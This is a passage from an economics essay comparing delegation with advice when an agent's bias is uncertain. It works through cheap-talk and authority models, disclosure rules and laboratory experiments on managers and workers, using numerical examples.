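An adviser can tell his client nothing if she knows his bias is +0.25, but he can tell her something useful with just two messages if she does not know the direction of his bias.

By symmetry, the two shares she might choose are equally far from 50%, so the adviser says "high" whenever the share he wants is above 50%. That happens when the right share is above 25% if he leans upward, or above 75% if he leans downward.

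Now suppose she hears "low". An upward-leaning adviser says this a quarter of the time and a downward-leaning one three quarters of the time, so the odds are three to one that he leans downward. The right share averages 12.5% in the first case and 37.5% in the second, so she chooses

1/4 × 0.125 + 3/4 × 0.375 = 0.3125

and, by the same reasoning, 0.6875 after "high". The variance of the state is 1/12, and the variance of her two choices is 0.1875². What she has failed to learn is the difference between them, about 0.048. That is well below the 0.0625 from full delegation, whereas with a known bias of 0.25 delegation was the better choice.

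The advice works because each kind of adviser makes the other easier to believe. If the client knew that her adviser leaned upward, she would take "low" to mean that the right share was close to zero, so he would avoid saying it. When she doesn't know which way he leans, "low" may also come from a downward-leaning adviser whose client should hold as much as 75%, so she invests 31%. An upward-leaning adviser whose client should hold 10% wants her to hold 35%, so he is content with 31%.

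For a bias of plus or minus b, up to 1/2, her two choices are 1/4 − b² away from the middle, so her loss is

1/12 − (1/4 − b²)²

Setting this equal to b² gives b⁴ + b²/2 = 1/48, so b ≈ 0.197. Full delegation is better than advice with two messages when b is below that value, and worse when b is above it.

### What a richer vocabulary adds

More messages can only lower that crossover, and in this example they remove it. Ottaviani describes an equilibrium in which the adviser names the share he wants, but never less than b or more than 1 − b, and the client follows his advice.

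Suppose b = 0.25 and he names 60%. The right share is 35% if he leans upward and 85% if he leans downward. These are equally likely and average 60%, so she has no reason to change his figure. If he names 75%, he almost certainly leans upward, and the right share is between 50% and 100%. That range averages 75%, so she follows him again. He gets the share he wants, or the closest one available, so he has no reason to name a different one.

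The outcome is the same as if she had let him choose any share between 25% and 75%. In either case, her loss is

b² − 4b³/3

or about 0.042. This is less than b² for every bias up to 1/2, so the best advice beats full delegation however small the bias is.

The interval from 25% to 75% is also the best set of options she could offer. If she knew that her adviser leaned upward by 0.25, she would cap him at 75%, and if she knew that he leaned downward by the same amount, she would set a floor of 25%. The floor does not affect an upward-leaning adviser, who never wants less than 25%, and the cap does not affect a downward-leaning one, who never wants more than 75%. She therefore loses no more by imposing both limits than she would if she knew the direction of his bias.

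| Arrangement | Loss when the bias is known to be +0.25 | Loss when it is +0.25 or −0.25 and only the agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with two messages | Not credible (0.083) | 0.048 |
| Best advice | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| Full delegation | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Delegation within the best limits | 0.042 | 0.042 |

If the client doesn't know the direction of the adviser's bias, her loss is unchanged under both forms of delegation and halved under the best advice. With a known bias, she could reduce her loss to 0.042 only by promising not to overrule the adviser. Now she can achieve the same loss while keeping the right to decide, because she never learns enough to want to correct him.

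### When one direction is more likely

The equilibrium in which the client follows her adviser's figure requires upward and downward biases to be exactly equally likely. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that his bias is 0.25 upward and a 40% chance that it is 0.25 downward. The average bias is then 0.05 upward, so if he recommends 60%, she chooses 55%. He foresees this and recommends a higher figure, so exact figures stop being credible, as they did when she knew the bias.

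At a bias of this size, the damage is small. With 60:40 odds, she chooses about 28% or 66%, depending on which of two messages she receives, and her loss is 0.049, barely higher than with even odds. Her loss rises to 0.054 with 80:20 odds and 0.060 with 90:10 odds. Full delegation, with a loss of 0.0625, does better than the two messages only once she is about 92% sure of the bias's direction.

When the bias is smaller, less uneven odds are enough to make delegation better than advice. With a bias of 0.1 in either direction, full delegation has a loss of 0.010, and the best advice has a loss of 0.0087 if the odds are even. At 60:40, the adviser can distinguish at most five ranges and the loss from advice rises to 0.0131, so delegation is better even though the average bias is only 0.02. For any fixed uneven odds, delegation is better once the bias is small enough, because its loss again falls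 faster than the loss from advice as the bias shrinks. Ottaviani conjectured something similar, that Dessein's result for small biases should still hold with some uncertainty around a positive bias.

I therefore read the even-odds example as a strong reason to keep control when the possible biases are large and the principal has little idea of their direction, but not as a general argument for keeping control. If she is fairly sure that the agent wants a little more than she does, her uncertainty about the exact amount makes little difference.

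Dessein (2002) had already considered disagreement that depends on something only the agent observes, so that the principal is unsure of both its direction and its severity (section 8.2, cited by Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof). Advice may then become more informative, and either keeping control or delegating fully can be better for the principal. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, also studied Crawford and Sobel's model with an expert whose bias is uncertain, and found cases in which the decision maker does better to keep control and ask for advice.

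### When the agent may have no bias at all

The principal may be unsure whether the agent shares her interests or is biased in one known direction. *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) studies investors who do not know whether a financial analyst's incentives are aligned with theirs, and shows that any such doubt rules out full revelation of the analyst's information. Under certain conditions, an aligned analyst can credibly report bad news about a stock but can never credibly report good news. Coarse ratings like those brokerages use arise as equilibria of the model.

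An extreme case shows the asymmetry. Suppose that a fraction p of analysts want the investor to hold as much of a stock as possible, whatever the state, and that the others want what she wants. Let c be the most that any report can persuade her to hold. A misaligned analyst always gives the report that leads her to hold c. An aligned analyst does the same when the right holding is above c, and otherwise reports the right holding exactly. The investor believes reports below c, because no misaligned analyst would make them.

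After the top report, she chooses the average state in which she might hear it. It comes from misaligned analysts in every state and from aligned ones in states above c, so

c × [p + (1 − p)(1 − c)] = p/2 + (1 − p)(1 − c²)/2, and therefore c = 1/(1 + √p)

If a quarter of analysts are misaligned, c is 2/3. An aligned analyst who knows that the right holding is 40% can say so and be believed, but one who knows that it is 95% cannot persuade the principal to hold more than 67%. The principal's expected loss is 1/27, or about 0.037. If she let the analyst choose any holding up to 100%, a misaligned analyst would always choose 100%, and her expected loss would be 0.083, the same as if she decided without advice.

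She would get the same 0.037 by delegating with the best cap, which is 2/3. The best cap rises slowly as misaligned analysts become rarer, and is still only 91% when one in a hundred is misaligned. Advice does as well as restricted delegation here, even though misaligned analysts are always biased upward, because they want so much that they would not imitate an aligned analyst with bad news.

A milder bias also makes some of the bad news unreliable. Suppose misaligned analysts want the investor to hold 20 points more than she would want to. A misaligned analyst whose client should hold 30% then wants her to hold 50%, as does an aligned analyst whose client should hold 50%. Ottaviani reports Morgan and Stocken's result that, in the uniform-quadratic model, the investor's response cannot follow the state (here, the right holding) continuously over any interval that extends above the size of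 the possible bias. With a possible bias of 20 points, exact reporting is therefore possible only when the right holding is 20% or less.

### Would it help to make the agent disclose its bias?

Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compared mandatory disclosure of an expert's bias with a regime in which the expert can reveal it only through cheap talk. They found many cases in which both parties may do better without mandatory disclosure. Rules on conflicts of interest, by contrast, are usually based on the assumption that clients are better off knowing about them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, requires investment advisers to tell their clients about financial conflicts of interest.

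For example, if the adviser who leans 25 points one way or the other has to disclose the direction, his advice becomes worthless. The client's expected loss rises from 0.042 to 0.083, and his own rises from 0.042 to 0.146. She could then delegate with the right cap or floor, but that would only bring her loss back to 0.042. With a bias of 0.1 either way, disclosure raises the client's expected loss under advice from 0.0087 to 0.031.

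According to Li and Madarász, secrecy helps because the more biased expert can communicate more precisely when the decision maker may take him for the less biased one. When the possible biases point in opposite directions, the less biased expert may also communicate more precisely. *To Disclose or Not to Disclose*, an earlier working paper by Li, considers a bias of unknown direction and finds that disclosure never benefits either party. It also finds that the decision maker does better when the two directions are closer to equally likely, which fits the losses at 60:40, 80:20 and 90:10 above.

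Disclosure can help when the possible biases do not offset each other. An example is the investor who faces a one-in-four chance of a misaligned analyst. If every analyst had to disclose his incentives, she would get the whole truth from the aligned ones and ignore the rest. Her expected loss would fall from 0.037 to 0.021, which is a quarter of 1/12. Aligned analysts would gain too, since disclosure lets them report good news. The case against disclosure is therefore strongest when the principal does not know which way the agent leans, and weaker when her main doubt is whether the agent is biased at all.

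### Will the agent admit to its bias?

A disclosure rule needs somebody to check what agents disclose, because an unchecked declaration is itself cheap talk. In *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024), an expert announces a high or low bias before learning the state, then gives advice. With one expert, no pure-strategy equilibrium reveals the bias truthfully unless the decision maker will ignore the later advice anyway.

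Suppose the adviser's bias is either 0.05 or 0.1. If he admits to 0.1, the client distinguishes only two ranges in his advice and invests 15% or 65%. If he claims 0.05, she distinguishes three and invests about 7%, 30% or 73%. An adviser with a bias of 0.1 will claim the smaller bias, because his expected loss is then 0.024 instead of 0.041. The client could try to make admitting the high bias more attractive by using a less informative equilibrium with anyone who claims the low one. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that any change large enough to persuade the more biased adviser would also make the less biased one claim the high bias.

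Competition can change this. In their model with two experts, the decision maker hears both experts declare their biases and hires one, who only then learns the state. The rejected expert does no better than one whose advice is ignored. If the loss from being rejected meets certain conditions, both experts declare their biases truthfully. In one example, the decision maker then does better than in any equilibrium without the declarations, though the example relies on a random device that everyone can observe.

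Consulting more experts about the decision itself is a less reliable remedy. Thordal-Le Quement's *The (Human) Sampler's Curses* models a decision maker who pays to consult experts one after another. Each expert is either unbiased or wants the highest possible action. Biased experts imitate unbiased ones to discourage her from asking anyone else, and she may be worse off with more experts available, or with more trustworthy ones. Karakoç's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* finds that one expert may be better than two if the decision maker is worried enough about extreme biases.

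### When the agent can stay silent but cannot lie

If penalties for false statements are severe enough, an expert never lies, but he can still stay silent. Li and Liu (2022) study this case in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, with an expert who leans up or down by a known amount and who may not know the state. They find that disclosing the direction of the bias hurts the decision maker when the bias is small and the expert is not too likely to be informed, and helps her otherwise.

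Suppose an adviser is equally likely to have a bias of 0.1 upward or downward, and knows the right share nine times out of ten. If the client does not know which way he leans, she treats his silence as neutral and invests 50%. An upward-leaning adviser then stays silent when the right share is between 30% and 50%, and a downward-leaning adviser stays silent when it is between 50% and 70%. The client's expected loss is 0.0107.

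If she knows that he leans upward, she suspects that his silence hides a low share, and invests only 32%. He still conceals a 20-point range of shares, now from 12% to 32%, so she learns no more from an informed adviser than before. But when he knows nothing, she should invest 50%, so her loss rises to 0.0140. Her suspicion helps her only when uninformed advisers are very rare. If 99% of advisers know the share, she responds to silence by investing 9%, which leaves an informed adviser very little room to hide anything, and knowing his bias lowers her loss from 0.0035 to 0.0028.

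In Li and Liu's model the expert prefers not to disclose his bias, so voluntary disclosure would achieve nothing. Mezzetti (2020), in *Manipulative Disclosure*, also studies verifiable information and a bias of uncertain direction. Some types of expert can lead the decision maker to exactly the outcome the expert wants, much as Ottaviani's adviser does with cheap talk.

### Evidence on disclosure

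These arguments assume that clients draw the right inference from what they know about an adviser, and experiments give some reason to doubt that secrecy works as well in practice. Chung and Harbaugh tested a game in which an expert recommends one of two actions to a decision maker, who can also choose neither. The expert benefits from either action, like a salesperson recommending one of two products to a customer who may buy nothing. When the decision maker did not know whether the expert favored one of the actions, biased experts lied more. Unbiased experts also distorted their advice, recommending the action a biased expert would not favor in order to look unbiased. Transparency about incentives could therefore improve communication. The game does not test the plus-or-minus example directly, because it has only a few options and a different conflict of interest.

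*The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments on advisers who reveal a conflict of interest. Disclosure can reduce clients' trust in the advice while increasing the pressure they feel to follow it, because clients who know what the adviser stands to gain may feel obliged to help him get it.

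## What changes when the agent must first find things out?

In the cases so far, the agent already had information, and the principal only had to decide how to use it. But a division manager looking for a good investment project starts out knowing little. How hard he looks depends on what he expects to happen to his proposal, so the principal's choice between delegating and keeping control also affects how much the manager learns.

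### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A chief executive with formal authority can always overrule a manager under her. But if she knows too little to pick a project herself, she approves whatever he proposes, so he has the real authority.

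In their model, several projects look alike until someone studies them, and some would be disastrous, so nobody picks one blindly. The executive learns what every project is worth with probability p, and the manager does so with probability q. Each chooses how hard to work, and a higher probability costs more effort. In a simple version, each party's favorite project is worth 1 to that party. With probability α both favor the same project, and otherwise each one's favorite is worth nothing to the other. Before the cost of effort, their expected payoffs are:

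| Who has the right to decide | Executive's payoff | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Executive | p + (1 − p)qα | pα + (1 − p)q |
| Manager | qα + (1 − q)p | q + (1 − q)pα |

If the executive has the right to decide, the manager's work matters only when she has learned nothing, so raising q is worth 1 − p to him per unit. If the manager has the right, raising q is worth 1 − αp per unit, because his alternative is to adopt her project, which suits him only with probability α. This is more than 1 − p, so delegation makes him work harder, but the executive loses control over which project goes ahead.

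Which effect is larger depends on how often they agree. Suppose that effort costs the executive p² and the manager 0.6q².

| Chance that they agree (α) | Who has the right to decide | Manager learns | Executive learns | Executive's payoff after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Executive | 63% | 25% | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | Manager | 75% | 13% | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | Executive | 50% | 40% | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | Manager | 80% | 10% | 0.33 |

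With these costs, she should delegate when they agree more than about 48% of the time.

At α = 0.8, the executive would do better still if she could bind herself not to investigate at all. The manager would then learn with probability 0.83, and her payoff would be 0.67 whoever had the right to decide. But once he is at work, she gains by investigating too, and he expects this. Aghion and Tirole therefore see an advantage in giving an executive too many managers to check closely, because this encourages the managers to take the initiative. Urgent deadlines and a reputation for rarely intervening have the same effect.

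Checking discourages effort here because neither party knows beforehand which project is right. But when both know what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, closer checking improves behavior.

Who decides also affects what the manager will share. Suppose he has a lead that would make the executive's investigation easier. If she decides and α is 0.4, he withholds it, because he gets his favorite project 50% of the time when she learns nothing and only 40% of the time when she learns everything. If α is 0.8, he shares it. A manager with formal authority always gains from a better-informed executive, because he can ignore her.

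As a middle course, the executive can let the manager start a project without approval but keep the power to stop it later at some loss. The executive then overrules the manager only when the stakes are high, so the manager has more incentive to work than if he had needed permission.

### When the agent chooses what to study

An agent also decides what to learn about. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, Deimen and Szalay (2019) find conditions under which asking an expert for advice gives him a reason to study what the principal needs, while delegating the decision lets him study only what he wants to know.

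Suppose a firm asks a consultant how far it should expand or shrink. Without news, both would leave the firm as it is. But the firm cares about long-run profit and the consultant cares more about next year's results, so they react differently to news. The change that is best for the firm and the change the consultant would prefer each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The consultant can study either one as closely as he likes, at no cost. The firm sees what he studies but not what he finds.

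If the firm delegates, the agent learns exactly which change is best for him and makes it. The firm's expected loss is then 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4.

If the firm keeps the decision, knowing his own best change is less useful to the agent. When his best change is 1, the firm's is only 0.8 on average, so the firm would discount his recommendation and he would want to exaggerate. If he had studied only the firm's best change, he would want to understate it instead. On finding it to be 1, he would expect his own to be 0.8 and recommend that, but the firm would work out the truth and choose 1.

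At one mix between these cases, the firm has no reason to adjust his recommendation in either direction. He learns the firm's best change exactly but his own only roughly. He can then report honestly, and the firm's loss falls to 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. Deimen and Szalay show that in their main case the firm prefers advice at any positive correlation. By their formulas, its loss from advice is exactly half its loss from delegation.

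This depends on several conditions, and I think the most demanding is that the firm must see what the consultant studies. If he could study in secret, he would learn his own best change anyway. Deimen and Szalay have in mind an in-house consultant who has to request the firm's files, but many outside experts are harder to watch.

Before the agent starts studying, the firm must also commit to keeping the decision. If it could choose after seeing what he had studied, it would delegate whenever the correlation was above 2/3, and he would study only his own best change. At lower correlations, he would learn just enough about the firm's interests to persuade it to delegate.

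Finally, large changes have to be common enough. Suppose the consultant knows only his own best change and can say only "expand" or "shrink". If changes are evenly spread, those two words convey 75% of what he knows, so he has little reason to remove his bias and studies his own interests. By the paper's formulas, delegation is then better for the firm at correlations above 0.8. In the main case, large changes are more common (the distribution has fatter tails) and the two words convey 50%. He is then indifferent between studying only his own best change and using the mix, and the result assumes that he does what suits the firm. With even fatter tails, he strictly prefers the mix.

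Keeping control can also lead an agent to learn more, the opposite of what happens to Aghion and Tirole's manager. Deimen and Szalay report that Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani found this in 2016, using Crawford and Sobel's model with costly information. The principal in that model cannot investigate for herself. She can only rely less on an agent who has not done enough work, which gives him a reason to do more. Aghion and Tirole's executive, however, overrules the manager because of what she herself has learned, even when he has done his work well. So we need to know why the principal would reject a proposal before concluding that keeping control discourages initiative.

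### Limits that make ignorance costly

A principal who delegates within limits can set those limits to give the agent more reason to learn. In Ball and Gao's model, an adviser chooses how much effort to put into a study that reveals either the exact state or nothing. The investor sees neither his effort nor the result. The adviser then picks one of the actions she has allowed.

With a bias of 0.1, an adviser whose study has failed wants 0.6, which is the average state plus his bias. Suppose the investor forbids every decision between 0.5 and 0.7. He likes 0.5 and 0.7 equally, and we assume he picks 0.5, which is what she would choose without information. The ban therefore raises his loss from a failed study by 0.01 and lowers hers by 0.01.

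The gap does little harm when the adviser's study succeeds, because it affects only one state in five and adds about 0.0007 to each party's average loss. It also raises the adviser's reward for learning the state from 0.083 to 0.093. Even if the adviser worked no harder, the investor would gain from the gap unless the study succeeded more than about 94% of the time.

In the uniform-quadratic model, when the bias is 1/4 or less, the best set of permitted actions has a gap around the uninformed agent's favorite action, however hard the state is to learn. It also has a cap, which is higher than for an agent who already knows the state because more freedom in high states is another reward for learning. With larger biases, a cap alone may be best. That cap lies between the actions the principal and the agent would each choose without information, so an uninformed agent still can't take its favorite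 action.

Ball and Gao also find that it can help to add a single option that both parties consider too high in every state. Suppose the bias is 0.3 and the investor allows any action up to 0.5, plus the single action 2.08. An uninformed adviser wants 0.8 and settles for 0.5. If he has learned that the state is above 0.99, he wants about 1.3, which is slightly closer to 2.08, so the extra option benefits him only if he has learned something. But it raises his reward for learning by only about 6%, and it takes away almost two thirds of what the investor gains from an informed decision. She comes out ahead only if that small increase makes him almost three times as likely to learn. Ball and Gao's example relies on effort that jumps in this way at a threshold. With smoother effort costs, their numerical results suggest that the option is not worth adding.

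With a gap, a slightly biased agent can be better for the principal than an unbiased one. If the adviser had no bias, both he and the investor would want 0.5 without information. A gap from 0.4 to 0.6 would motivate him to learn, but the investor would lose 0.01 whenever his study failed. If he instead has a bias of 0.03 and the gap is moved up by 0.03, his reason to learn is unchanged. After a failure he picks 0.43, and she loses 0.0049. When he is informed, his decisions are 0.03 too high, and she loses 0.0009. If his study succeeds 70% of the time, her average loss is 0.0021, compared with 0.0030 with the unbiased adviser.

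This advantage exists only if learning takes effort, but not so much that the gap stops being useful. It also applies only to small biases. In Ball and Gao's calculations for the uniform-quadratic model, the principal's preferred bias never exceeds about 0.045.

### Choosing an agent with different beliefs

The principal may also gain from an agent who shares her goals but is less sure of the answer than she is. In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, the two parties want the same thing but start from different beliefs. Suppose a president must choose between policies R and L, one of which is right. She thinks R is right with probability 0.7. Her minister can study the question as closely as he likes, but removing more uncertainty takes more effort. Because the effort is his and not hers, she wants him to study more than he would choose to.

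A minister who shares her belief mainly makes sure that he will choose R when R is right, and gives less attention to the case for L. One who thinks the two policies equally likely studies more, but gives both mistakes equal weight, while she cares more about the one she considers likelier. If her belief in R is μ, the best minister for her starts with a belief of

√μ / (√μ + √(1 − μ))

which is about 0.60 when μ is 0.7. This belief does not depend on how costly it is to study. The next table gives the results for one level of cost.

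| Minister's initial belief in R | Chooses correctly if R is right | Chooses correctly if L is right | President's estimate of his overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 95% | 44% | 80% |
| 0.60 | 89% | 66% | 82% |
| 0.50 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Without any study, the president would expect to be right 70% of the time, so most of the benefit comes from having a minister who studies at all. In this example, choosing a minister with the right beliefs adds only 2 points, and to do so she has to know what he believes before she appoints him.

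A later version of the paper, in Senkov's *Essays in Strategic Information Provision* (2023), uses Lyndon Johnson and Walter Heller as an example. Heller chaired Johnson's Council of Economic Advisers and helped create the War on Poverty, but he also argued for fiscal restraint. The example fits the theory but does not test it, since presidents choose advisers for many reasons.

In Ball and Gao's model, the principal forbids the safe choice. That would not help here, because there is no compromise between R and L to forbid, and forbidding R would exclude the policy that is more likely to be right.

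The president can get the same result while keeping the decision. Suppose the minister with a belief of 0.60 studies as if the choice were his and then recommends a policy. She concludes that L is right with probability 72% if he recommends L, and that R is right with probability 86% if he recommends R. She follows him either way, and because he expects that, he has the same reason to study as if he were deciding himself.

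If the president keeps the decision, there is also an equilibrium in which she ignores the minister and he learns nothing. Delegation avoids this risk. The equivalence assumes that she hears only his recommendation, not his evidence, and that a policy is either right or wrong. It fails for an investor choosing what share of her wealth to invest, because she could adjust her adviser's figure towards her own belief.

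## What do people do when they face this choice in experiments?

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof studied this choice in a laboratory at the University of Amsterdam with 466 participants, 230 in a first wave in the summer of 2014 and 236 in a second. Half played managers and half played workers. A manager could keep a decision and hear the worker's advice, or delegate it to the worker with any limits she chose.

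### The game

The manager needs one of three projects, and the right one depends on a state that only the worker sees. In three of the four states, both want the same project. In the fourth, the conflict state, the manager wants A, the worker wants C, and B is a compromise. The table shows how many points each project gives them, with the manager's points first.

| State | Project A | Project B | Project C |
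|---|---|---|---|
| A is best for both | 80, 80 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B is best for both | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| C is best for both | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| Conflict | 120, 10 | 80, 80 | 10, 120 |

The probability that interests agreed, q, was 0.75, 0.6 or 0.4, split equally among the three aligned states. The manager knew q but not whether she was in the conflict state, so she was unsure of both the worker's bias and the right project.

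When q is 0.6, each aligned state has a 20% chance and the conflict state has 40%. A manager who decides without any help should pick A, which pays her 64 points on average. If she delegates fully, the worker takes C in the conflict state, and she gets

0.2 × (80 + 100 + 100) + 0.4 × 10 = 60

which is less than she would get by deciding blind. If she delegates but forbids C, she gets

0.2 × (80 + 100 + 10) + 0.4 × 80 = 70

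With the ban, she earns 90 fewer points when C is best for both but 70 more in the conflict state, which is twice as likely.

If she instead keeps control and always follows the advice, a worker in the conflict state will say "C", so two out of three recommendations of C will come from that state. She would then earn more by choosing A whenever the worker says "C", which pays her 80 on average, against 40 for choosing C. But then no worker would say "C", even when it was the right project for both. If her response to each message is predictable, her best outcome is for the worker to say "A" when A is best for both and "B" otherwise. That pays her 70, the same as delegating without C.

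### How an unpredictable manager does better

She can earn about 75 if the worker cannot be sure how she will respond to "C". Suppose she follows that recommendation 7 times out of 11 and picks A the other 4. A worker in the conflict state who says "C" then gets 120 points with probability 7/11 and 10 points with probability 4/11, an average of 80. Saying "B" gets him 80 for certain, so he is willing to say either.

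In equilibrium, he says "C" 5 times out of 11 in the conflict state. When the manager hears "C", there is then a 52% chance that C really is best for both, and she earns an average of 57 from either A or C. She is therefore willing to choose between them at random. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium because both players randomize their actions.

Compared with delegating without C, the manager gets more when C is best for both (64 points on average instead of 10) and less in the conflict state (66 instead of 80). Weighted by how often these states occur, the gain is 10.7 points and the loss is 5.5.

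No form of delegation can achieve this, because a worker who makes the decision is certain to get the project he picks. If the manager allows C, the worker takes it in every conflict state, and if the manager forbids C, it is unavailable even when both of them want it. The risk of ending up with A deters the worker from claiming C some of the time, but still leaves C available when it is the right project.

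A manager who could commit to these odds would do better still. By making the gamble very slightly worse for the worker, she could get him to say "B" whenever there was a conflict, and she would earn about 81. In *Communication versus (restricted) delegation* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, the mixed equilibrium comes relatively close to the best scheme that uses chance. So a list of allowed actions is as good as any other rule only when rules cannot use chance, or when chance would not help. Chance would not help in the uniform-quadratic model. The paper notes that others proved in 2009 that restricted delegation is the best of all possible schemes in that model.

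### How much freedom managers gave

Participants first played 20 rounds with advice and 20 with delegation, in either order, with a new anonymous partner each time. Managers then chose between the two. The next table covers the last ten rounds of required delegation, when managers could decide only which projects to allow.

| | q = 0.75 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best set in theory | A, B and C | A and B | A only |
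| Managers allowed all three | 66% | 14% | 13% |
| Managers allowed two | 29% | 64% | 45% |
| Managers allowed one | 5% | 23% | 42% |
| Average number allowed | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The most common choice was the best one at q = 0.75 and q = 0.6. Managers tightened the limits as interests diverged, but at q = 0.4 many still gave too much freedom. Allowing only A would have earned them 83 points on average, compared with 73 for allowing A and B and 43 for allowing everything.

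With all three projects available in the conflict state, workers chose C, which suited them best, about 75% to 87% of the time and otherwise usually chose the compromise. They rarely retaliated when the manager limited their choices, although people who resented such limits have done so in other experiments. When C was best for both but the worker could choose only A or B, the worker could retaliate by picking A, which left each of them 10 points worse off. Workers did this in only 3% to 10% of such cases.

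### What workers said and whether managers listened

In the rounds with advice, workers could describe the state, recommend a project or say nothing useful. In the second wave, each worker could give only descriptions or only recommendations. In the table, saying "C" means either recommending C or claiming that the state is the one where C is best for both.

| | q = 0.75 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
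| Says "A" when A is best for both | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| Says "B" when B is best for both | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Says "C" when C is best for both | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Says "B" in the conflict state | 43% | 61% | 62% |
| Says "C" in the conflict state | 54% | 31% | 26% |
| Admits the conflict or gives no information | 2% | 7% | 12% |
| Manager follows "B" | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| Manager follows "C" | 50% | 35% | 23% |

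Workers almost always told the truth when they and the manager wanted the same thing, and almost never when they didn't. At q = 0.4, they revealed more information than standard theory allows, because the conflict state is so likely that the manager should pick A whatever she hears, so the worker has no reason to prefer one message to another.

At the two higher values of q, behavior resembles the mixed equilibrium, but the proportions differ. In equilibrium, workers in the conflict state would say "C" 91% of the time at q = 0.75 and 45% at q = 0.6, but the actual workers said it less often. Managers would follow "C" 64% of the time in both cases. Given how the workers actually behaved, the managers were too suspicious. At q = 0.6, the averages in the table imply that following "C" earned about 64 points and choosing A instead earned about 48, yet managers picked A nearly half of the time.

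This equilibrium doesn't require any individual to randomize, because a worker who meets a different manager each round faces an uncertain response even if every manager has a fixed habit. Still, of the workers who saw the conflict state more than once, about 35% changed their message at q = 0.75 and 60% at q = 0.6.

The match with the mixed equilibrium calls for some caution because that equilibrium was added late. *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation* (Dominguez Martinez and Sloof, 2016) derived its predictions by assuming that nobody randomizes, and turned to mixed strategies only when discussing the results. By 2017 the predictions included the mixed equilibrium. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof did not preregister the experiment. Preregistration was uncommon in 2014, and they argue that it adds less when a formal model fixes the hypotheses. That is a fair defense of the prediction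 about limits, which follows from simple arithmetic on the payoff table and did not change between versions, but a weaker defense of the choice of equilibrium.

Comparing q = 0.75 with q = 0.4 also means comparing two waves that used different sets of messages. The wave itself seems to have mattered, because at q = 0.6, the only value both waves used, advice influenced managers significantly more in the first wave than in the second.

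### Keeping control was usually the better choice

When managers could choose, they kept control in 63% of cases at q = 0.75, 65% at q = 0.6 and 71% at q = 0.4. The differences are not statistically significant. Participants interacted only within small groups, so the 466 people provide just 50 independent observations. With so few, a modest effect of q could easily have gone undetected.

Managers delegated much less often when they could not set limits. In the last ten rounds of the second wave, they could only delegate fully or keep control, and the share who delegated fell from 35% to 15% at q = 0.6 and from 29% to 6% at q = 0.4. An experiment that offered only full delegation would therefore have greatly overstated how attached these managers were to control.

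Most of them seem to have chosen sensibly, judging by their earnings in the earlier rounds. The figures below are average points per decision, compared with what a manager would have earned by always picking A.

| | q = 0.75 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with advice | 23.0 | 9.6 | −3.5 |
| Gain with delegation | 21.2 | 0.9 | −9.5 |

At q = 0.6, advice was clearly better than delegation. Managers gained 9.6 points from advice, which is between the theoretical gains of 6 points for a manager whose responses are predictable and 11 points in the mixed equilibrium. Delegation should also have gained them 6 points, but more than a third of the time they allowed workers a set of options other than the best one. At q = 0.4, managers would have earned more by ignoring the workers.

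These results do not contradict Dessein's ranking of delegation above advice, because his agent is tempted to exaggerate in every state. The Amsterdam workers had no reason to lie in three of the four states, and the manager could not tell when they had a reason. Advice can then be more valuable than letting the agent decide, as it can when the adviser may lean either way.

### Principals who would not delegate

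Lai and Lim (2012), in *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, had earlier let principals choose between full delegation and advice in two games. In one, the agent's favorite action is the principal's least favorite in every state, but the principal and agent agree about all the other actions. A principal who keeps control can refuse the bad action, and the agent has no reason to mislead her about the rest. Principals in this game almost always kept control, and agents told the truth.

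In the other game, the agent always has an incentive to claim that its interests match the principal's, so in theory its advice is worthless and the principal should delegate. Principals delegated more often than not, but a non-negligible fraction kept control, and some agents gave them useful information.

Lai and Lim explain this with a level-k model, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, such as telling the truth. A level-1 player does what is best against level 0, a level-2 player does what is best against level 1, and so on. A principal who expects her agent to think only a step or two ahead will expect some honest advice, and may reasonably prefer taking that advice to delegating. This expectation matched the agents' behavior, so she is not necessarily making a mistake when she departs from the equilibrium prediction.

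Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out in the 2016 version of their paper that Lai and Lim's principals could not limit the agent's choices when they delegated. In the game with one bad action, delegating everything except that action would have done as well as taking advice, and many principals might have chosen it. In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's own experiment, managers could delegate with limits, but they still preferred to keep control about two thirds of the time.

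### Honest workers or trusting managers?

The advice may have been so informative because some workers disliked lying, as in Kartik's model. In the last part of the Amsterdam experiment, every worker played a separate game that tested this. The computer drew a number from 1 to 6, and the worker reported a number to a manager and earned more for a higher report. In this game, 34% of the workers always reported truthfully, and 39% always reported 6.

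Yet the same workers hardly ever admitted to a conflict of interest when advising a manager, and how much a worker exaggerated in the number game barely predicted whether he lied in the conflict state (the correlation was 0.10). There are signs that workers were mildly reluctant to lie outright. At q = 0.6, workers who could only describe the state disclosed the conflict 16% of the time, compared with 2.5% for those who could only recommend a project. Recommending C is self-serving, but it is not a plainly false statement like "the state is 3".

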